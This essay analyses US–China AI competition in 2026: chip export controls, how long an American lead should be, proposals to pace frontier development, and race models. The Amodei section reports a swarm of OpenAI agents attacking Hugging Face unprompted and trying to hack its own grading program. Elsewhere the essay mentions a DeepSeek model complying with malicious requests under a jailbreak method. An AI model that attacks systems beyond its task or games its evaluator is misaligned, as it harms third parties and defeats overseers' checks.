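In the summer, Beijing began to approve imports of Nvidia's H200 chips case by case. ByteDance and Tencent received some of the first deliveries. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* added that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the power to run them.

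Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle. That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion total revenue for the quarter. At an assumed $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, roughly a ninth of the 850,000 H200s that CNAS thought the cap would allow. By McGuire's method, 96,000 H200s would raise China's 2026 installation by about 24 percent instead of 250 percent.

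On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping H200 chips to China and expected no more such sales. China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the outlet that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones.

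This is a problem for Triolo's case, which depends on China being willing to buy. The revenue was small, and China did not become noticeably more dependent on American hardware. Supporters could reply that the offer came too late, after three years of controls had convinced Beijing that it couldn't rely on American suppliers. The H200 episode can't show whether China would have bought more under a steady sliding scale that began in 2022, but it suggests that Washington can't restore the old relationship just by raising the limit.

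### The policy in December 2026

Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case in early December, but it had tightened other controls. The November rule on remote access limits total compute instead of the quality of each chip. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule covers a data centre, or a linked group of them, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. About 570 chips at the January rule's limit of 21,000 units each would reach that level. The threshold is also fixed, so unless officials raise it, fewer chips will be needed to reach it as chips get faster.

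Congress was preparing to restrict sales of newer chips by law. In July Senator Jim Banks got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the final package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congress had not yet passed the package. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, but H200 sales could continue case by case.

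The ban would rule out McGuire's scenario of 2.5 million GB300s in 2027. It would also block Blackwell sales that the reasoning behind the H200 decision could now support, since Nvidia announced in November that it had shipped its first Rubin systems, which put Blackwell a generation behind. But the bill sets a minimum period rather than a distance. If it became law at the end of 2026, the ban could expire in mid-2028, the year Nvidia plans to release Feynman. By then Blackwell would be well over 18 months old and at least one generation behind, and a president could make the same case for selling it to China that Trump accepted for the H200.

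## The case for a lead long enough to slow down or bargain

The dispute over the H200 was about how far behind to keep China. People who worry mainly about AI safety ask what the United States would do with its lead. They think a lead is worth having because the United States could give some of it up, either to develop AI more slowly and test it for safety or to make concessions in a negotiation.

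### Plans that count in months

Safety research takes time, and companies in a race have little to spare. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next generation of systems safe, even if AI does most of the safety research.

An earlier version of the argument leaned towards the largest possible lead. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), warned that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because democracies in a tight race with authoritarian states would have to abandon caution. On this reasoning, a government has no reason to stop at a fixed lead, such as twelve months.

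Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, asked what developers could do with different amounts of time. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years of slow, controlled development. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work. In Plan C, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to get AI systems to the point where people can hand the remaining work over to them, even if the result is rough. In Plan D, hardly anyone in charge is interested, and a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute. The plans suggest that extra time remains useful for years, but the ten years in Plan A come from an agreement, not a lead.

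Plan C also concerns a company's lead, which is different from a country's. A lab that is six months ahead of China may be only six weeks ahead of another American lab. If it stops to do safety work, it will lose customers to that rival long before China catches up. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, which also uses the label Plan C, assumes that a responsible company is in front and is willing to accept such losses, for example by slowing down for several months. Without a company like that, a country can use its lead for safety work only if its main developers slow down together.

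In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute itself recommends using the existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. A later president could then decide whether to slow down.

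### Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic thought the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling and preventing Chinese labs from using foreign data centres or copying American models.

One reason to want such a long lead is to have time to fix software flaws before an adversary can exploit them. In April Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit such flaws by itself. Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had fixed those bugs. In the paper's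 preferred scenario, China would not have the equivalent of an American model released in 2028 until 2029 or 2030.

Anthropic also argues that a close race discourages caution, because companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments hesitate to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that American labs set the frontier, but they don't show that those labs grow more careful as China falls further behind. American labs also compete with one another, and a longer national lead would do little to ease that pressure.

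The claim about bargaining has less support. Anthropic writes that prospects for productive engagement with China are best when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage", and expects such an advantage to provide leverage over AI governance, strategic competition and trade. A rival far behind might welcome a mutual limit because the limit would stop the leader from pulling further away, but it might also refuse any agreement that made its inferiority permanent. Bauschard raises a worse possibility, that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, he writes that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort while it still could.

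To use its lead as leverage, the United States would also have to offer China something. It could offer chips or slower American development, but either would use up part of the lead. It would therefore have to decide how much of the lead to give up, and the 2028 paper does not propose an amount.

The paper treats a twelve-month lead as a minimum but sets no maximum, and Anthropic hopes the lead will still be growing when it reaches twelve to twenty-four months. The paper rejects the idea of a finish line and describes an "ongoing contest for advantage". Yet its own reasons for wanting a lead could have been used to decide how long a lead is enough. For example, if the operators of power grids and banks needed nine months to repair the flaws a new model finds, a nine-month lead plus a margin would be enough for that purpose. Each new model would find more flaws, so the country would need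 to keep its lead but not keep lengthening it.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September Amodei proposed that American companies use some of the time their lead gave them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for the change. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become much faster since about the summer. The second was that, over the same period, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. The agents had also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

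He said he had not supported calls for a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so safety researchers could have learned little from the extra time. By 2026, researchers had models that misbehaved in ways worth studying. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, a step Anthropic committed to taking immediately. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, especially China.

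Bauschard reports that Amodei sees China as a limit on what the first two steps can achieve, because democracies can slow down only by the amount of the lead their companies have over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, China could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding and perhaps dominate democracies militarily. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he therefore wanted Washington to refuse China both powerful AI chips and the machines for making them, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres. The November rule on remote access has since met part of this request.

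His limit is hard to reconcile with the year or two he wants. In October, Sullivan estimated the American lead at about six months, and in November, Dan Wang estimated it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. If democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, they can gain six to nine months on their own, and using all of it would leave them level with China. The rest would have to come from an agreement with Beijing or from a longer lead.

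Amodei wants both. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as saying that export measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The essay gives a purpose for the lead and a limit on how fast to use it up, but on this evidence, like Anthropic's paper, it sets no maximum size for the lead.

### The American response

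Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that competition for customers and investors was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry set its own pace. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could protect the leading company's position.

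Republican leaders were less receptive. Like Trump, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, prioritized staying ahead of China. He said the country would lose its edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Amodei, however, had not proposed a halt. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted labs to be accountable for what they create but also insisted on staying ahead. Beijing rejected the plan because of the export restrictions.

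Commentators disagreed over whether the United States could slow down without giving China the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. The historian Hal Brands thought it could, but in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) he urged Washington to work seriously to secure matching restraint from China.

The White House took up some of the proposals without accepting a slowdown. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asked for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted to maintain export controls. In December he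 said he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026). Until someone can arrange such a freeze, both statements lead to the same policy of not pausing.

### How long a lead lasts

A slowdown gives up the lead only if the leader slows by enough for long enough. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China advances at a steady speed. If American developers stop altogether, China catches up in six months. If they continue at half China's speed, the lead lasts twelve months, because they make six months' worth of progress in that time while China makes twelve. At three-quarters of China's speed, it lasts twenty-four months. In general, if the leader moves at a fraction *s* of the rival's speed, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (1 − *s*) months.

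Developers who slow down gain only as much time as the lead they use up, whatever speed they choose, which is the logic of Amodei's limit. If they use up a six-month lead at half speed, they take twelve months over work that would have taken six at China's speed, so they gain six months. At three-quarters speed, they take twenty-four months over eighteen months' worth of work and again gain six. The speed only determines when the extra time comes. A government that expected dangerous capabilities within the year would want to slow down sharply and soon, whereas one that was unsure when they would arrive might prefer to spread the time out.

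A government can also keep part of the lead in reserve. If it is six months ahead and wants to stay at least four months ahead, it can give up two months of lead. At half China's speed, it would reach that floor after four months. In the example Amodei gave ChinaTalk, a country two years ahead spends six months on safety and is still eighteen months ahead. Each extra month of lead above the floor is then worth as much as a month of safety work, so a government would also have to decide how much safety work it needs before it could set a ceiling on its lead.

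### Forethought's argument from compute

These sums assume that the two countries would otherwise move at the same speed, which Parrack (2026) disputes in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October analysis for the research organisation Forethought. He accepts the safety case for pacing and asks whether it would damage American security. He concludes that it seems unlikely to do serious damage, because the country's main advantage is its lead of several years in compute, which matters much more than its lead of a few months in research.

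Parrack puts the national compute advantage at about nine to one, but a single leading American lab has only roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes the American lab's research only about 1.9 times faster when the two labs' models are equally capable, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

If that is right, an American lab can match its rival's pace while running at 1 / 1.9, or about 53 percent, of full speed. The lead then stays the same length for as long as the conditions last, and a year's worth of full-speed progress takes nearly twenty-three months, which gives the country almost eleven extra months. Over two years' worth of progress it would gain nearly twenty-two, close to the upper end of what Amodei wanted.

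An American lab that slows down frees a larger share of its compute than it loses in speed. It could match the Chinese lab's speed with the same amount of compute, which is about 29 percent of its own, and put the other 71 percent into safety, security or serving customers. Parrack suggests that the United States might instead use twice as much compute for research as China does and still have plenty left over. His figures imply that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a lab with twice its rival's research compute would work about 1.4 times as fast. Its lead would grow by about five months a year, even at only three-quarters of its full speed.

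He adds that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about seventeen times as much left for everything else (8.5 units against 0.5, starting from nine against one). This assumes a single American research effort. If three American labs each used that much, the ratio would be fifteen to one.

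Pacing might also slow development less than it seems to. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace could avoid some of these setbacks. However, the evidence comes mostly from one company, and working more slowly doesn't guarantee fewer accidents.

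If American labs have recently been working at full effort and 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should be growing by almost eleven months a year. The estimates made between April and November, from Chan's several months to Wang's six to nine, are imprecise enough to hide some growth, but they don't suggest growth that fast. Perhaps, as one would expect from Parrack's argument, compute has only recently begun to speed up progress as AI takes over more of the research. Or perhaps Chinese labs are making up much of the difference by copying.

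### Theft, copying and dependence

The arithmetic assumes that the rival advances at a steady speed through its own research, and theft would break that assumption. If China stole a model that saved it four months of work, an American lead of six months would shrink to two. If the United States then moved at half China's speed, the lead would last four months instead of twelve. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as other states can steal it, and says that frontier labs are not on course to secure themselves against a state. He sees this as a reason for pacing, which would give labs time to improve their security. But the slowdown is safe only once that work is done, so a prudent government would improve security before it used up much of the lead.

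Copying works more gradually. Anthropic says in its paper that Chinese labs create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers, and also use those models as tools in their own research. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company again asked for tighter controls in July and said that rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised copying.

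*America First*, a self-described speculative essay, suggests that if developers elsewhere owe much of their progress to learning from American models, a slowdown in American labs would slow them too. Coordination among the American labs might then be enough to preserve their lead.

Suppose both countries begin at the same speed, and China owes 60 percent of its speed to its own work and 40 percent to copying. If American labs drop to half speed and the benefit from copying also falls by half, China drops to 80 percent of its old speed. A six-month lead then lasts twenty months, instead of the twelve it would last if China kept its full speed. The effect would take time to appear, because Chinese labs could go on learning from models already available. They might also respond by building up their own research, and then their dependence on copying would fade just as the United States was relying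 on it.

Better security would weaken this effect, since a rival that can't copy American models isn't held back when those models improve more slowly. Better security would also make the rival slower to begin with. An American government therefore shouldn't count both the full benefit of stopping the copying and the full benefit of China's dependence on it.

### If China gets more compute

Parrack considers what would happen if the United States slowed down and export controls failed. Some chips already get past the controls. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers containing advanced American chips to China, according to Anthropic's paper.

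The table shows how the necessary pace changes with the national compute ratio. It starts from Parrack's figures and assumes that a lab's edge is proportional to the national ratio and that research speed scales with the square root of compute.

| American compute as a multiple of China's | Leading American lab's compute edge | Its research speed at full effort, relative to the Chinese lab | Share of full speed needed to keep the lead |
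|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 53% |
| 6 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 65% |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 93% |

Rhodium Group estimated a ratio of six to one for 2027, or twelve to one with strict enforcement and no H200 licences. Rhodium counts compute somewhat differently from Parrack, so the comparison is approximate. Even at six to one, American labs could run at about two-thirds of full speed without losing ground, but at three to one they could hardly slow down at all.

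China might also pool its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, which is a real but limited danger. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China and the leading American lab held a fifth of the national total, that lab would still have 1.8 times as much as all of China. By the same square-root rule, it could keep pace with China while running at about 75 percent of its full speed. A realistic Chinese project would be smaller, because pooling all its compute would require China to stop using AI for everything else. The danger would be greater if American compute were divided among many companies of similar size, or if the best American labs used most of theirs to serve customers.

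A government planning a slowdown would have to worry about China's largest developers and about any project the state might assemble from several of them. Comparisons with smaller developers can make a lead look safer. For example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

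*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the safety rules campaigners were asking for would slow American developers by perhaps 1 or 2 percent, which is tiny compared with a tenfold advantage in compute. That is a good reply to people who say any safety regulation would lose the race, but it doesn't settle whether the country could slow to half speed without losing.

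The United States might also misjudge its lead and fall behind by accident. Parrack's figures, which assume labs with equally capable models, suggest it could recover. A lab that had kept its compute could return to full speed and regain 0.9 months every month, making up a three-month deficit in a little over three months. If China were ahead, its AI researchers would be better too, and the American recovery would take longer. This is a reason to set the minimum lead well above zero, and to start speeding up before the lead shrinks to that minimum.

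## Does extra advantage ever stop mattering?

Some critics of seeking the largest possible lead think that beyond some point, a wider gap between the best American and Chinese models changes little. They would set a capability standard or a target for how much of the world uses American technology, instead of aiming for a gap. Supporters of the largest possible lead think a wider gap always matters, or might suddenly matter a great deal.

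### Goals for use instead of a gap

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), Colin Kahl, a Stanford scholar and former Pentagon official, argues that the competition has no single finish line. He divides it into contests over the most advanced models, over chips and data centres, over the technologies and standards other countries adopt, and over AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another, so the United States and China could each be ahead in different areas. Kahl judged the difference between the best American and Chinese models already marginal for routine work such as summarising documents or answering customers.

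Kahl and Mitre still see value in a lead, and in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* they want strict export controls. But they expect that as powerful models become easier to get, being first may matter less than using them well. They complain that American security agencies lack early access to the latest models and buy technology slowly. An agency that takes a year to buy a model gains little from a few more months of lead.

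In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, a Stimson Center essay, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) put even more weight on the use of AI. They argue that models close to the frontier can greatly raise productivity if enough factories, hospitals and banks adopt them, though small differences in performance may be decisive in some military tasks. They also think adoption depends on trust, and cite a survey in which 72 percent of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States and other Western democracies. Much of their evidence for China's advantage concerns industrial robots and automated ports, which is weak evidence of how well China uses frontier models.

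David Sacks has proposed a threshold of 80 percent. In 2025 he told an audience in Pittsburgh that the United States would have won if American companies had, say, 80 percent of the AI market in five years, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. If Huawei had 80 percent, he said, something would have gone badly wrong. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes a version in which American technology makes up 80 percent of global compute. Kahl and Mitre quote a third, in which 80 percent of the world uses the American "tech stack", meaning the full set of chips, software and services.

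A target for the American share of AI compute is different from a target for the American share of model use. Kahl wrote that American firms already controlled about 70 percent of the world's AI compute, so the compute target was nearly met. The American share could be much lower when measured by which models people use. A company in Kenya that runs a free Chinese model on rented Nvidia chips counts as American by compute and Chinese by model use.

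Sacks's test has a point at which the United States has enough, but he still watches the gap between models. In July 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place on a coding leaderboard. Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). A leaderboard doesn't measure market share, though a better Chinese model might eventually win customers.

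### What a capability standard would list

A full capability standard for the United States might require that:

- operators of power, water, banking and telephone networks can repair serious flaws before the best available attacker exploits them;
- AI companies can stop foreign spies from stealing their models;
- health authorities can detect an engineered pathogen and start making a treatment or vaccine within a set time;
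- the armed forces can start using a new model within a set number of weeks;
- nuclear forces and their communications could survive an attack planned with AI.

The government could test the first requirement without knowing any Chinese secrets by having the best American model attack copies of the networks and seeing whether the defenders keep up. As long as the United States leads in hacking ability, this test is harder than a Chinese attack would be. If China took the lead, passing would prove much less. The standard therefore works best with a small minimum lead, large enough to cover errors in estimating the gap.

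### Three shapes of payoff

The best goal depends on what another month of lead is worth. The benefits could level off as the lead grows. They could arrive all at once, when the leader crosses a threshold that gives it decisive power. Or they could compound, with each month of lead helping to produce more.

If benefits level off, a government should stop extending its lead when another month would do more harm than good. Suppose the first six months of lead are worth 50 points, the next six 25, and the next six 12.5. If the drawbacks of each extra month, such as lost sales, public spending and quarrels with allies, amount to 2 points, the government should stop at about 15 months. If they amount to 4 points, it should stop at about 9. The rational goal is then a lead with a ceiling. If nearly all the benefit comes in the first few months, a capability standard with a small minimum lead would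 do almost as well.

If decisive power came all at once at a lead of 24 months, a country that could reach that lead would aim for exactly 24. A country that couldn't reach it would mainly want to keep its rival from getting 24 months ahead, which it could do while level with the rival or even a year behind. But nobody knows where the threshold would be. If it were equally likely to lie anywhere between 12 and 36 months, each extra month of lead in that range would add about four percentage points to the chance of crossing it. A government that valued decisive power highly enough would then seek a 36-month lead, which in practice might look just like seeking the largest possible lead.

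Supporters of the maximal-lead goal rely on the idea that a lead compounds. Compounding is a reason to hurry, because if a lead grew by half every year, one month gained today would become about five months in four years. But the benefits of a lead can level off even while the lead compounds. In that case, a government should build up its lead early and later use some of it, perhaps for safety work.

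Some formal work assumes that extra advantage never stops mattering. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Each unit of capability then adds as much security as the last, however wide the gap, and a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. The formula can't show that a limited lead is inadequate, because it assumes that no lead is sufficient.

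### A race in which a lead can be enough

Later researchers started from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance of disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

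When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by going below *s* − Δ, so its expected payoff from trying to win is at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore choose the safety level at which these payoffs are equal, *s* = Δ/*e*, without giving the second team a reason to lower its own safety to win.

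With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent risk of disaster. A lead of 0.5 allows complete safety, and any further lead adds no more safety. In this model, a lead equal to the enmity between the teams is therefore sufficient, even though only one team can win.

Reducing enmity can lower the risk of disaster, as a larger lead can. For two teams whose capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average risk from 67 to 42 percent. The model covers a single race that ends when the first AI is built, so a sufficient lead in the model needs to last only until then.

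### When two countries would pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically valuable thinking. A state that races and wins runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, while one that pauses is slower but completely safe, and may still win.

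The model has four main variables. The first is the capability gap between the states. The second is technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the stronger state less certain to win. The third is the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0, where a safe loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The fourth is the cost of losing control, *C*, measured relative to the benefit of a safe win, so *C* = 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

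A state will answer its rival's pause with a pause of its own if

*C* ≥ *W* × *q* × (1 − exp(−*B*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

Here *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, *s* is the safety level of a state that races (0.85), and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ represents the speed it gains by racing. When *W* is smaller, a state loses less if its rival wins, so it will pause at a lower *C*. The table uses the model's formulas with σ = 0.1.

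| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Level states: *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | Level states: *C* needed to pause even if the rival races | State that is 0.2 behind: *C* needed to pause if the leader pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.3 |

If the states are level and the winner takes everything, both race when *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

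A lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the follower less willing, because the follower would probably still lose if both paused. At a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. With *C* = 2 and *W* = 1, the leader pauses while the follower keeps racing. If *W* falls to 0.5, both pause. This is a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that a large advantage gives the best prospects for talks with China, unless the leader can also make losing less bad, perhaps by promising to share the benefits of its AI.

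Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states make more than one decision, can choose something between a pause and a race, and may disagree about the danger. Their model also takes *W*, the winner's advantage, as given, so it can show how reducing it would help but not how large it will be.

### How much a head start is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three companies rather than two countries, and separates the size of the prize from how much finishing earlier improves the odds of winning it. In its main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The companies in that scenario put half their compute into research and take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

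If a head start were half as decisive, the companies would put only 8 percent of their compute into research. The same progress would take about 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent. The results would be nearly the same if the prize instead made up half as much of what the companies have at stake.

Gan's formula for the odds also gives diminishing returns to a longer lead. Against one rival, a one-year head start raises a company's chance of winning from 50 to 71 percent. A second year raises it to 86 percent and a third to 94. The third year adds less than half as much as the first, though a very valuable prize could still justify it.

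The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario and isn't an estimate of the real risk. If the risk is 25 percent, competition for the prize explains on average 44 percent of the difference in danger between racing and following a common speed limit, compared with 65 percent in the main scenario. Governments also care about military security, which the model leaves out.

### The case for a decisive step

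The strongest reason to expect a large *W* is the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a technological advantage sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in a letter by Dan Wang, reproduced in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*). The idea became popular in Washington after ChatGPT's release, alongside the belief that human-level AI would arrive soon and suddenly, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

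One way to gain such an advantage is through AI that speeds up its own development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a forecast that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a country with a six-month lead would be ahead by what used to be five years of progress.

Another route is military. AI might disable an enemy's command systems through cyberattacks. Some analysts also fear it could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or create an impenetrable missile defence. A country that could do all this might be able to disarm a nuclear rival.

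Governments may also want to be first because they trust themselves more than their rivals. In the winner-take-all model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a country that thinks its own AI would be safer than a rival's has an extra incentive to race, equal to the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference in the probability of one. If that loss would be ten times the value of the prize, and the country thinks its AI is ten percentage points less likely to cause a disaster, the extra incentive is as large as the prize. But the country gets the same safety benefit whether it wins by a week or by two years.

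### Fast followers, slow adoption and theft

A decisive advantage has to last long enough for the leader to use it. Wang doubts that it would, because Chinese labs are close enough to follow soon after an American breakthrough. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. Sullivan estimates the gap at six months and Wang at six to nine, but even nine months is a short time to secure lasting dominance.

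Drexel made a similar case in June in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026), pointing out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He added that even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubted that AI would suddenly begin to improve itself. That point is weaker now, because by September Amodei reported that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The nuclear comparison is also less reassuring if progress becomes ten times as fast, because a few months could then matter as much as those four years.

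Copying makes wide leads harder to keep than narrow ones. A second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), assumes that a follower closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader, so it gains twice as much from a gap that is twice as wide. In the main scenario that share is about 11 percent, and if the leader stopped advancing, copying alone would halve the gap in six and a half months. Even if the benefits of a wider lead never levelled off, the growing effort needed to maintain it could give a government a reason to stop widening it.

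Slow adoption limits the value of a lead in models mainly when the follower adopts faster, as Klaassen and McDonald think China does. New inventions have to pass through procurement, production and training before an army or an economy can use them. If the United States has a six-month lead in models and both countries take two years to adopt them, it still starts using the new capability six months before China. If China takes eight months less than the United States, China starts two months earlier.

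Theft could end a lead more abruptly, as Parrack warned. Given these doubts, a lasting decisive advantage is less likely but still possible. It would require AI to improve so fast, or disable a rival's forces so completely, that the rival had no time to copy, steal or adapt.

### Why nuclear advantage levelled off

Nuclear retaliation limited the value of extra warheads. Suppose 100 warheads are enough to destroy a country as a functioning society, and its enemy has 1,000. If the country launches a surprise attack that destroys 90 percent of them, the enemy still has 100 left for retaliation. The country could double its own arsenal and still face destruction unless the new weapons also destroyed more of the enemy's. American officials drew on this reasoning when they adopted strategic sufficiency in 1969.

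For AI to have a similar limit, the weaker country would need some way to do unacceptable damage however far behind it fell. Nuclear weapons may already provide one. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a country can't safely use a lead in AI to conquer a nuclear power. The lead could still bring wealth, influence and an advantage in smaller conflicts, so the limit would apply only to its most extreme use.

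The threat of sabotage is a weaker reason to think extra advantage stops mattering. A country that is behind could threaten to attack its rival's data centres, but Rendall and colleagues note that cyberattacks might not do enough damage and that bombing would risk nuclear war. Losing control of AI would harm both countries, but that danger comes from haste rather than from a large lead, since a country could be two years ahead and still proceed carefully.

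If AI could eventually overcome nuclear deterrence, a growing lead might endanger the leading country before it became decisive. Rendall and colleagues think governments would probably hesitate to start a war over a technology that many officials still regard as science fiction. But they think a nuclear power might risk war rather than let its rival gain decisive power, especially if it could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. If a lead became decisive at 24 months, a country 20 months ahead would have given its rival a reason to attack without yet being able to prevent the attack. Unless it could extend its lead to 24 months quickly or in secret, it might be safer with a smaller one.

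## Would a different goal change the sense of loss?

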